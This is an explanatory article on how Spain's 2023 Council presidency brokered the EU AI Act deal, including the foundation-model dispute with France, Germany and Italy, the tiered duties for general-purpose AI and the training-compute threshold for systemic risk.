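# Spain's 2023 EU Council presidency and the deal on the AI Act

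## How the AI Act reached Spain's presidency

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a few uses of AI, puts duties on those who supply or use it for sensitive purposes, and regulates the makers of the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. From July to December 2023 Spain chaired the Council of the European Union, where the governments of the 27 member states meet. During those six months Carme Artigas, Spain's Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI, negotiated the law's main terms with the European Parliament. A dispute over large AI models nearly stopped the law, but the two sides reached a deal in December after a final session spread over three days.

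### How the EU makes a law

Most EU laws follow the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission drafts a text, Parliament and the Council each examine and amend it, and it becomes law only if both adopt the same wording. They have up to three attempts, called readings, and the first has no time limit, as the Council of the EU explains in *The ordinary legislative procedure*.

In practice, Parliament and the Council usually negotiate before they finish even the first reading. They do so in trilogues, closed meetings with the Commission to agree one text. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, traces them to Germany's Council presidency in 1994 and dates their spread as standard practice to Spain's in 1995. Negotiators held 973 trilogues in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term. Politicians settle the contested points, and staff work on the wording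 between meetings. Everyone works from a table with four columns, one for each institution's version and one for the compromise. On the AI Act, staff marked a row green once they had a provisional agreement, yellow if Parliament still had checks to make, and red if it needed a political decision. Any agreement reached in a trilogue is provisional until Parliament and the Council adopt it by vote.

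Two members of the European Parliament, the Italian Brando Benifei and the Romanian Dragoș Tudorache, led its negotiating team. The member state holding the Council's six-month rotating presidency chaired the Council's meetings and negotiated for all 27 governments.

A presidency decides very little by itself. The Council of the EU describes the role as neutral by definition, so the country in the chair may not favour its own preferences or those of another member state. In practice, the role is less strictly neutral. Häge (2019), in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, writes that governments have over time given the chair procedural powers to structure the agenda and broker agreements, and that a holder could use them for its own ends. Frois Fidalgo (2026), in *EU Decision-Making Masterclass*, a Council official's guide to the institution, adds that the presidency can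 decide how to group issues and how fast talks move. Spain used those powers a good deal in the autumn of 2023.

Spain could not offer Parliament a concession that the other governments had not authorised. Ministers had set the first negotiating mandate, known as a general approach. Changes to it went through Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, which the presidency also chairs. The presidency first consulted national experts in a working party. It then sent the ambassadors a note on where Parliament and Council differed, asked how much "flexibility" they had, and took their answer into the next trilogue as a revised mandate.

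Spain's notes all have the same title. The one dated 10 July, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), is a good example of the method. Parliament wanted to require every member state to set up a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment in which companies can develop and test AI under supervision. The governments had made sandboxes optional. Spain asked whether they would accept an obligation if countries could meet it jointly or by joining an EU-level sandbox. The ambassadors gave Spain a revised mandate on 14 July, four days before the trilogue.

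The Council's voting rule, the qualified majority, lay behind the ambassadors' answers. A law needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, and those states must hold at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* adds two details that mattered in 2023: a blocking minority needs at least four states, so three governments cannot stop a law however many people they represent, and an abstention counts as a vote against. The European Public Law Organization's textbook *Seven Steps for Comprehending the European Union* puts Germany at 18.72% of the population and France at 15.11%. Together they are just over one percentage point short of the 35% needed to block, but they would still need two more governments to join them.

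### Three versions of one law

By 1 July 2023 each institution had its own text. The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted AI by what people use it for. It banned certain practices and allowed a list of high-risk uses, such as assessing creditworthiness, on strict conditions. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider had to run a quality management system, draw up technical documentation and put the product through a conformity assessment. Systems that interact with people, or that generate or manipulate images, audio and video, had lighter transparency obligations. This scheme works best for systems with a definite purpose. It fits poorly with a model that can draft a poem, screen a job applicant and write software, and the Commission had proposed no special rules for such models.

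The Council unanimously adopted its general approach on 6 December 2022. *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (Pingen, 2023) reports that the governments narrowed the definition of AI to systems developed through machine learning and through logic- and knowledge-based approaches. They also added an article on general-purpose AI, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days before the Council adopted the text, too late to influence it.

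Parliament had half a year longer to settle its position. Its two lead committees backed a draft in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The European Parliament's *AI Act* describes the draft as including tailor-made rules for "foundation models like GPT". In 2023, "foundation model" meant a large model, trained on broad data, on which developers could build many applications. The full Parliament confirmed the position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to IO+'s *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*.

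The main differences between the two mandates were these:

| | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | Rules for general-purpose AI systems that may serve high-risk uses; the Commission could adjust the requirements later | Requirements for the models themselves, set directly in the law and applying before a model goes into a product |
| Facial recognition | Ban on live identification by police in public places, with exceptions | Wider ban on live identification, with no exceptions; ban on identification after the event, except to prosecute serious crimes with a judge's authorisation |
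| High-risk uses | No duty on users to assess effects on fundamental rights; exemptions for small firms in credit scoring and in life and health insurance | Users must assess effects on fundamental rights before putting a system into use; AI that influences voters counts as high-risk |

Besides facial recognition, Parliament's bans covered predictive policing, the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet, and emotion recognition by police, at borders, at work and in schools, according to the Benton Institute's *European Parliament takes steps towards regulation of artificial intelligence*.

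Spain's presidency, which as mediator would be expected to stress common ground, saw a narrower gap on foundation models. In a Council of the EU note of 28 November 2023, it told the ambassadors that the Council and Parliament had targeted different parts of the chain from model to product but seemed to share the same concerns. This matches the two texts, in which both governments and Parliament wanted to spread responsibility more fairly between the companies that make general-purpose AI and those that build on it.

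### Artigas and the five trilogues

Artigas came to government from business. In January 2020 she became Spain's first Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI, a new post in the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation. In *Del Reglamento Europeo de la IA hacia la necesaria gobernanza global* (Artigas, 2024), she describes the EU's approach as a "third way" between leaving data and AI to a handful of large companies and putting them in the hands of governments able to impose mass surveillance. She believed that the EU could regulate AI without killing innovation or giving up rights.

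Her government's official aims were similar. Linklaters' *Spanish EU presidency and the AI Act* (2023), a law firm's briefing from the start of the presidency, lists the conclusion of the AI Act among Spain's main goals, with a text that would protect fundamental rights without undermining innovation. Executives from 160 companies had just warned in an open letter that the law might undermine innovation. At home, Spain also had a draft scheme for the EU's first AI sandbox and a new agency to supervise AI. Spain plainly wanted to finish the law and get credit for it, but none of this committed it to a side on foundation models or policing.

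Spain also held a general election on 23 July. The government promised that the vote would not disrupt the presidency, and there is no sign that it disrupted the AI Act negotiations. Negotiators held ten technical meetings between the July trilogue and 25 September.

The first of the five trilogues took place on 14 June 2023, immediately after Parliament's vote, while Sweden still held the Council presidency. The three institutions set out their priorities and told their staff to start work on the whole text. Spain led the Council's side in the other four trilogues, starting with the easier issues.

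On 18 July the negotiators agreed on the duties of providers and users of high-risk systems, the rules for the bodies that assess those systems, and the provisions on technical standards. They also reached a compromise on most of the chapter on support for innovation, including sandboxes. Spain had also hoped to settle the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that day, and had asked the ambassadors to consider a version limited to public bodies, but the question was still open in November.

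The third trilogue, in Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October, went less well. Negotiators endorsed another batch of uncontroversial articles. Spain had also planned to settle which systems count as high-risk, which uses belong on the list, and how far the law reaches. The presidency told ambassadors in a Council of the EU note of 17 October 2023 that talks on all three were inconclusive.

Participants called the fourth round, on 24 October in Brussels, "very bumpy and sluggish", according to Table.Media's *Negotiators make progress on AI Act* (2023). The round produced an agreement on how to classify high-risk systems. Under the approach that Spain had put to the ambassadors in the Council of the EU's note of 25 September 2023, a system on the list of sensitive uses is high-risk by default, but its provider may conclude that it poses no significant risk. The provider must then document that judgement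 and register the system, and the authorities can check it. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) describes the exemptions as covering "purely accessory" work, such as a narrow procedural task or polishing a text with a grammar checker. Consumer and privacy activists disliked the idea of companies assessing their own products.

The negotiators spent the rest of that session looking for compromises on foundation models and police use of AI but reached none. In November the talks on foundation models broke down.

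By then most of the law's articles had at least provisional wording, but the Council of the EU's note of 24 November 2023 lists twelve political topics for the fifth trilogue, which would run from 6 to 8 December. They included fines, access to source code and the date on which the law would start to apply. The presidency deliberately linked some of them. It told the governments that some form of fundamental rights assessment, which they had never asked for, was "absolutely necessary" for an overall deal, and that the issue was closely tied to the bans and the police exceptions. Accepting the assessment might therefore give the governments more room to negotiate on policing. The presidency acknowledged that member states had very little room to move on the bans themselves. Two questions could still prevent a deal: foundation models and police use of facial recognition.

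### Was it now or never?

Artigas writes that her team entered the talks knowing that if they didn't reach a deal during Spain's presidency, there would probably never be one. She has an obvious interest in saying so, because it makes the deal look like a bigger achievement, so her claim is worth checking against the calendar.

The AI Act did not have to be agreed by December 2023, because a first reading has no time limit and the Commission's proposal would remain on the table when Belgium took over the Council presidency on 1 January 2024. The main obstacle was the European Parliament election in June 2024. DLA Piper (2023), another law firm, estimated in November that a failure to agree would leave Belgium "only a few weeks" to resolve the file before Parliament dissolved. Morgan Lewis wrote that a failure could push the talks into early 2024 and raise the risk of further delay. A Reuters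 report carried in VOI's *EU Lawmakers Approve Key Parts in AI Act* also warned that the election could disrupt the talks. None of these sources predicted that the Act would never be agreed.

Belgium's schedule would have been tight, judging by how long the law actually took. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the deal to 9 December 2023 and the Council's final approval to 21 May 2024, 164 days later. Had negotiators reached the same deal on 1 January and finished at the same pace, the approval would have come on 13 June, just after the election. This is a rough estimate, because the institutions could have moved faster and only Parliament's vote, which comes before the Council's, had to happen before its members left. A January deal could probably still have passed in time. A March deal looks doubtful, and Belgium would have started with up to twelve open topics.

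After the election, new members of Parliament would have had to take up the text, with Hungary chairing the Council from July. Whether they would have finished it is guesswork. In 2026 Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the law's high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, which lends Artigas's claim some support because the desire for strict rules had evidently weakened. But delaying parts of an existing law falls well short of refusing to pass one. The evidence supports a narrower claim than hers, that without a deal in December the law would have been at serious risk of not passing before the election, and that a later version might well have been weaker.

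DLA Piper thought the pressure to meet the deadline might push reluctant lawmakers towards a compromise, and a chair who wanted a deal had good reason to encourage that belief. The pressure also gave leverage to any government that could accept having no law, or could at least appear to.

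## Should the law bind the makers of foundation models?

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to legal duties for the companies that make foundation models, such as OpenAI, Google or the French start-up Mistral. The three governments wanted the companies to regulate themselves. The Commission had left such duties out of its 2021 proposal, but Parliament considered them essential and wanted them for all foundation models. Spain proposed light duties for all of the models and heavier ones for the most powerful.

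### Parliament's duties for every model

Parliament put its rules in a new Article 28b, which applied to providers of foundation models but not to businesses that merely used them, as Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains. Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have had to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the December deal, lists further duties for providers of models that generate content. They would have to disclose that the content came from AI, design the model not to produce illegal material, and publish a summary of the copyrighted works in its training data.

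No leading company met this standard in 2023. That June, Stanford researchers graded ten providers against twelve of Parliament's requirements. Tech Brew (2023) reports that Google's PaLM 2 scored 27 out of 48, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 25 and Meta's LLaMA scored 21. The best score, 36, went to Bloom, an open-source model from Hugging Face, a far smaller company than Google or Meta. This gives Parliament's position some support, because it suggests that compliance did not depend mainly on a company's wealth. But the scores measured what providers already did, and full compliance might still have been expensive.

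### Spain's tiers

The Commission was first to suggest treating the strongest models differently. It floated a "two-tier compromise solution" orally at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023). Spain worked the idea out in a Council of the EU note to the ambassadors on 17 October, and added a category for widely used systems:

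| Category | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks | Document the model and its training; evaluate it against standard benchmarks; give information to businesses that build on it and let them test it |
| "Very capable" models | Models beyond the current state of the art, identified at first by the computing used to train them | The duties above, plus red-teaming by outside experts, a system to assess and reduce risks, and independent audits |
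| General-purpose systems used at scale | Systems with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users (provisional figures) | Red-teaming by outside experts and a system to assess and reduce risks |

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Spain gave a separate reason for each category. Businesses that build on a model need to know how it works so they can comply with the law themselves. The strongest models may have abilities that nobody fully understands yet, and Spain mentioned massive disinformation and risks to life or public health at large. Widely used systems carry higher risks because so many people rely on them. A new AI Office inside the Commission would enforce the rules and could suspend a model as a last resort. Levies on the companies in the two upper categories could pay for its extra staff.

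This looked like a workable compromise for about two weeks. In *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, Kohn and van Neerven (2023) write that an agreement on tiers seemed within reach after the trilogue of 24 October, and that Parliament had dropped its plan to apply the same rules to every model.

Spain's draft legal text of 5 November required the makers of all foundation models to document their models' performance and limits and to show that they complied with copyright law. Makers of the most powerful models, which Spain now called "high-impact", would also have to register them in a public EU database, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. The Council and Parliament still disagreed about who should define this group. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the law entering into force, while Parliament thought the decision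 was too important to leave out of the law.

A second draft, from 7 November, proposed that the Commission alone supervise foundation models. It could demand access to a model, order a provider to comply and impose sanctions, according to Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). Digital Watch's *EU Council's Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* adds that a scientific panel would advise on high-impact models and monitor their safety, and that the draft left the size of the penalties undecided.

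### The walkout and the non-paper

At a meeting of the Council's working party on telecommunications on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy objected to any regulation of foundation models, Kohn and van Neerven report. The next day, Spain's team met Parliament's to discuss the same subject. Parliament's representatives left the room together because Spain had no clear negotiating mandate, Table.Media reported. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member Axel Voss, was among those who left. He told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that at that moment he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%". By the following Wednesday he was back to 50–50.

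France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint non-paper on Saturday 18 November, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. A non-paper lets governments set out a position without formally tabling it. In the paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the three governments supported the law as a whole and praised Spain's search for a compromise. They argued that the AI Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". They saw the inherent risks in how people applied AI systems, so they wanted the law to cover general-purpose systems and leave the underlying models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They opposed "un-tested norms" for models and rejected a two-tier approach outright.

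The mandatory part was small. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short description of what the model can and cannot do. The card might include the model's size, intended use, and results from bias studies and red-teaming. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report breaches to it, and it should make suspected violations public.

The three governments wanted an initial observation period without sanctions. After that, penalties "could" follow only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the breaches, and only after an analysis of the failures and an impact assessment. A company that refused to publish a model card would initially have risked little more than bad publicity. A Reuters report in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) described the commitments as voluntary and binding only on companies that signed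 up, which is hard to reconcile with a compulsory card for every model.

There was a reasonable case for waiting. Spain itself acknowledged in its October note that the tools to predict and measure the capabilities of the strongest models did not yet exist. A law based on the best guesses of 2023 could have been slow to correct, whereas developers could revise a code of conduct as they learned more. The proposal was much weaker on what would happen if a developer ignored the code.

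"This is a declaration of war," a Parliament official told Euractiv (*France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models*, 2023). Spain replied only that it appreciated the contribution and would keep working towards an agreement. On 21 November negotiators took up a softer text from the Commission, which kept the tiers but relied heavily on codes of practice. They met again on 27 November but made no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

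### Could three governments stop the law?

France, Germany and Italy together represented about 47% of the EU's population, well over the 35% needed to block a law. Blocking also required at least four states, but an abstention by any other government, however small its country, would have met that requirement.

It is unclear whether the three member states that later signed the non-paper had a fourth on their side. Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported in mid-November that "several" member states, including France and Germany, opposed Spain's tiers, but that might mean only those three. On 21 November, Table.Media expected the Council to have no qualified majority for statutory rules on foundation models.

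Using the block would also have been politically difficult. Ministers vote on a law as a whole, so the three governments would have had to bring down an AI Act that they had just welcomed in writing. Parliament could veto the law too, and Voss said publicly that it could not accept their proposal. Spain needed a text that both Parliament and the three governments would accept.

### Does the risk lie in the model or in its use?

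Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to "regulate the applications and not the technology" if it wanted to compete at the top. A serious argument for this view is that the same model can help a pupil with homework and rank job applicants, but only the ranking can keep somebody from getting a job. A law on ranking applicants would address that harm whichever model the employer uses, without restricting homework help. Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, director of the think tank European Centre for International Political Economy, made a similar point at a conference in Brussels. According to Brussels Signal's *Spain working to rescue EU AI regulation amid French revolt* (2023), he said that people can misuse electricity too, and that this is not reason enough for EU regulation.

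Electricity is an odd example, because governments regulate power stations as well as appliances. Some harms also occur before anyone uses a model, so rules about applications do not cover them. TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* describes a report by the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, which argued that developers may violate people's privacy when they collect training data. Other risks are not tied to any particular application. For this reason, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* argues that duties for highly capable models widen the law's scope without abandoning its risk-based approach.

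The governments' non-paper called for developers to report red-teaming results and secure their models against abuse. Both measures concern the model before anyone has built a product on it. The governments therefore accepted that developers had to deal with some risks, but did not want the law to force them to, at least initially. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, said an exemption would go "completely against the European values of protecting the public". Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) quoted him in their own proposal for the law.

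### Who can fix a fault?

Suppose a small company builds a recruitment tool on another firm's model, and the tool gives women lower scores. The company can change its instructions to the model, test the tool more thoroughly or withdraw it. It usually cannot inspect the training data, and it may not know which tests the developer ran. Yet the Commission's original proposal would have placed the main legal duties on the company and required the model's developer only to cooperate. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains that the Commission mostly had in mind models trained for one task, and expected companies to get the information they needed from their suppliers.

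Application developers may struggle to get the contract terms they need from a supplier like OpenAI or Google. Stanford CRFM called it "myopic" to put all the burden on these developers, because model providers often have the bargaining power to shape the contracts. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized companies, wanted the law to set requirements for foundation models. DigitalEurope, an industry association whose members include developers of such models, argued against a two-tier regime.

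People who build and use applications still make decisions that no model developer can control, such as which data to feed in and whether a person checks the result. They therefore need their own duties, which nobody in the talks proposed to remove. The three governments could also answer that model cards would supply much of the missing information. But if a card was poor or missing, the recruitment company could only complain, and the developer would at first face no penalty.

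The case for binding duties is strong, at least for documentation and disclosure, and even part of the industry accepted it. In *Regulation of Foundation Models/General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the European AI Forum, an association of European AI organisations, joined the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies in criticising Spain's tiers for using computing power as a yardstick and adding bureaucracy. Their counter-proposal still included documentation and internal red-teaming for all foundation models. Developers who kept their models closed would also have faced outside red-teaming before release and independent checks afterwards.

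### Would binding duties hurt European firms?

Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, feared that very large companies could comply with the AI Act while smaller ones, such as Aleph Alpha, would struggle. This is plausible, because the same amount of paperwork is a greater burden for a start-up than for Google. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told TIME that regulating only applications was the only way to prevent "US regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the American companies already in the lead. Germany's representation in Brussels said that regulating foundation models "too much too early" would hinder innovation, especially at the companies developing them.

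Few of the critics put a figure on the burden. Stanford CRFM challenged developers to name the especially onerous requirements, and informally estimated the cost of the disclosures it thought the law should require of every commercial provider. It judged that 13 of the 16 items would add very little to a provider's existing costs. The other three, on data sources, a summary of the data, and risks and their mitigation, would involve "some cost". The estimate leaves out legal staff, a large omission because a company the size of Mistral would have lacked them. It also covers lighter duties than Parliament's. The researchers could not confidently estimate the cost of their proposed upper tier, but they expected it to be small compared with the cost of building the models in that tier.

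Spain's tiers largely addressed the concern about start-ups. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* cites an estimate by the think tank The Future Society that about ten providers would fall into the "very capable" category, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, supported tiers because they would let competitors to the big companies emerge without onerous restrictions. Researchers and civil society groups also backed Spain's proposal in a joint letter, according to Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*.

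It is therefore odd that governments anxious to protect small European developers opposed a scheme that placed its heaviest duties mainly on American ones. A better reason than the one they gave is that France and Germany hoped their companies would grow, and a company that caught up with OpenAI would move into the upper tier. According to Reuters, the governments argued that customers might trust European providers less if lighter rules applied to them. That reason is weak, since a provider worried about trust could have followed the stricter rules voluntarily.

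European firms include those that buy access to models as well as those that develop them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, thought Europe was far more likely to produce applications built on American models than to produce competing models. If so, most European companies stood to gain from binding duties on developers.

### Did Mistral and Aleph Alpha change the governments' minds?

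Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in the EU, argued in March 2024 that the two start-ups "tipped the scales" by using their access in Paris and Berlin (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). Drawing on research by the German group LobbyControl, it counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. The company met Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Habeck and Wissing, among others, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat that August. In its lobbying papers, Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate applications and leave models alone, which became the German government's position.

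The central figure in France was Cédric O, a former secretary of state for the digital economy under President Macron. In 2022, while in office, he said "we need more regulation". He later became a part-owner of Mistral and an adviser to it. He helped organise the executives' open letter against Parliament's text in June 2023, and in October he warned that the AI Act could "kill" Mistral. He and Mensch also sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI. The Observatory reports that France's ethics authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in tech companies. French senators criticised what they saw as a conflict of interest, but the Observatory cites no ruling that he broke these conditions.

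These records show that the companies had unusual access for their size (Mistral had only 22 employees) and that their arguments overlapped with the governments' later position. They cannot show what France and Germany would have done without the meetings. That would require evidence such as internal drafts from before and after a meeting, or officials' accounts of what changed their minds.

The shared argument is poor evidence of influence, because it was already widespread. The Commission had built its 2021 proposal around uses of AI. Microsoft asked the Commission in March 2023 to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that the Observatory obtained. In October, Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) warned against a framework with too many overlapping layers of obligations.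 Access does not reliably produce results either. The Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with industry and trade associations, yet the Commission was the first to suggest the tiers.

The timing is more suggestive. When France chaired the Council in 2022, it proposed duties for general-purpose AI. Mistral was founded in April 2023, and by the autumn France was leading the opposition to rules for models. But the chair is supposed to be neutral, so the 2022 text may be weak evidence of what France wanted. ChatGPT's release in between had also made AI a question of industrial policy. Macron announced €500 million for AI "champions" in June 2023, and two months later Germany said it would nearly double its funding for AI research, to almost €1 billion over two years. An internal memo from Germany's economy ministry had recommended in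 April that the ministry make itself "visible" in AI, so at least some of the courting came from the government's side.

Later academic work is sparse, includes some student theses, and does not settle the matter. Sabbaghian and Singh (2025), in *Strategic Governance and Soft Power*, a qualitative case study in a journal of the University of Tehran, examine Mistral and Aleph Alpha through policy documents, consultations and legislative negotiations. They deliberately do not assume that companies captured the process. They find that such firms could influence the rules through consultations and negotiations, and they express concern about unequal access. Their method cannot isolate the effect of a particular meeting.

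The governments were open about their interest in these companies. Bruno Le Maire, France's finance minister, said "before regulating, we must innovate" and cited Mistral as a promising company. Habeck said at an Aleph Alpha press conference that Europe would gain little from having the best regulation but no European companies. The evidence is consistent with governments wanting national champions and listening closely to the firms they had picked, but it does not show that the firms persuaded the governments to adopt a policy they would otherwise have rejected.

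Aleph Alpha's own record also complicates the lobbying explanation. Andrulis said in October that foundational technology needed no regulation, but that same month his company signed the joint statement accepting duties for every foundation model. On paper, Berlin ended up asking for less regulation than the company had offered to accept. When the ambassadors discussed the issue on 1 December, France was still pressing for "regulated self-regulation", while Table.Media found other countries somewhat more flexible. These apparently included Germany, where the watchdogs had counted those 12 meetings.

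## The tiered rules agreed for general-purpose AI

A Commission draft of 19 November 2023 broke the deadlock. It kept two tiers but softened the duties, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The draft replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", or GPAI model. Every provider would have to use a model card to document how its model worked, as France, Germany and Italy had proposed. Models that posed a "systemic risk", identified at first by the computing used to train them, would carry extra duties. The Commission would also draw up non-binding codes of practice to help providers comply. The draft did not mention sanctions.

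Spain adjusted its compromise again at the end of November, still without the support of France, Germany and Italy, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. The ambassadors nevertheless approved a revised mandate on 1 December, as Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate* reported.

Negotiators settled the question in the first session of the last trilogue, on 6 and 7 December. The result was close to the Commission's draft, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe's co-legislators are pulling out*. The codes stayed in, but they would complement the legal rules rather than replace them, so the three governments lost on the main point of the dispute.

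### What providers must do

Under the AI Act, a GPAI model must display "significant generality", competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and be suitable for building into other products (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

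The provider of a GPAI model must keep technical documentation and give businesses that build on the model the information they need. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. A recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the law, suggests how detailed the summary should be. *Why EU lawmakers won't allow the AI Act to fall*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes a draft under which a provider could list its main data collections and describe the other sources in general terms. This would help copyright holders enforce their rights without exposing trade secrets.

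Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, including by red-teaming them, and assess and reduce the risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

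Open-source models have a partial exemption. Agence Europe reported after the December deal that they would be exempt unless they posed a systemic risk or formed part of a high-risk system on the market. The exemption in the adopted Act is narrower. Open-source providers are free from the documentation duties but still need a copyright policy and a training summary.

A provider can show that it complies by following a code of practice or by some other means. The legal duties apply even if it ignores the code.

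### How the threshold works

The law presumes that a GPAI model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

The threshold is a total number of operations, not a speed. Agence Europe called it "10 yottaflops" and described it as a measure of computing speed. The European AI Forum and Aleph Alpha had made a similar mistake in October, when they read the abbreviation in Spain's proposal as operations per second. A computing cluster that performs 10^18 operations per second reaches the threshold after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. If the threshold were a speed, a developer would need ten million of those clusters running at once to reach it, so the rule would apply to nobody.

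A common estimate of the total is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter, for a total of about six.

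A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has a total of 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same data comes to 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it. With this much data, a model crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The research group Epoch AI puts Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 just under the threshold and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at 3.8 × 10^25.

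Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and change the threshold as technology develops.

### Is training compute a good measure of risk?

The European AI Forum and Aleph Alpha argued that the amount of computing used to train a model was unrelated to its potential risk. They also said it did not correlate with capability, except as a sign that the model was large. They expected any fixed threshold to need constant updating and to be easy to get around.

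They were wrong about capability. Epoch AI finds that training compute and scores on standard tests are correlated closely enough to estimate compute from the scores when a developer keeps its figures private. The estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so they can put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B above the threshold, at 1.5 × 10^25, when the true figure was below it, at 7.9 × 10^24.

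The other criticisms of the training-compute threshold are stronger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a model below the threshold today may be more capable than one that was above it in 2023. Some newer models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, which isn't counted as training compute. A model's risk also depends on who can use it and what safeguards it has, not just on its capability.

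Stanford CRFM instead proposed classifying models by the effect they have already had on society, since a fault in a model that millions of people rely on can do more damage than the same fault in one that hardly anyone uses. Possible measures included the number of paying customers, applications built on the model and people using those applications. The AI Office would set the threshold and could change it quickly. The researchers acknowledged that, of these measures, every provider would directly know only its number of customers. Impact also becomes visible only after release, which is too late if the concern is that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

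An advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. It works reasonably well for deciding which models to examine first, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of danger. The power to designate other models covers some of what compute misses. The criteria for designation include a model's reach, and they still include the figure of 10,000 business users from Spain's October proposal.

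The number of models above the threshold has grown quickly. Epoch AI identified 33, from 12 developers, in a list that runs to mid-2025, and could not rule out another 22. The total in 2026 is therefore higher, though it is hard to say by how much. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) concludes, as critics had argued in 2023, that regulators using a fixed threshold will have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

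### Who won?

Agence Europe wrote after the deal that Parliament's approach to foundation models "seems to have prevailed". Corporate Europe Observatory saw a major victory for the large technology companies, in which negotiators deleted most of Parliament's binding obligations and left only transparency rules for all but the most powerful models. A comparison of the three texts gives some support to both:

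| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding duties for every foundation model | Self-regulation through codes of conduct | Binding duties for GPAI models; codes of practice help providers comply |
| Documentation | Technical documentation and instructions for businesses building on the model | Model card | Technical documentation and information for businesses building on the model |
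| Training content | Summary of copyrighted works, for models that generate content | No separate duty | Summary of all training content, and a copyright policy |
| Reducing risks | Every provider, with independent experts | No legal duty; the model card could report red-teaming | Only providers of models with systemic risk |
| Illegal content | Models that generate content must have safeguards against it | No separate duty | No separate duty |
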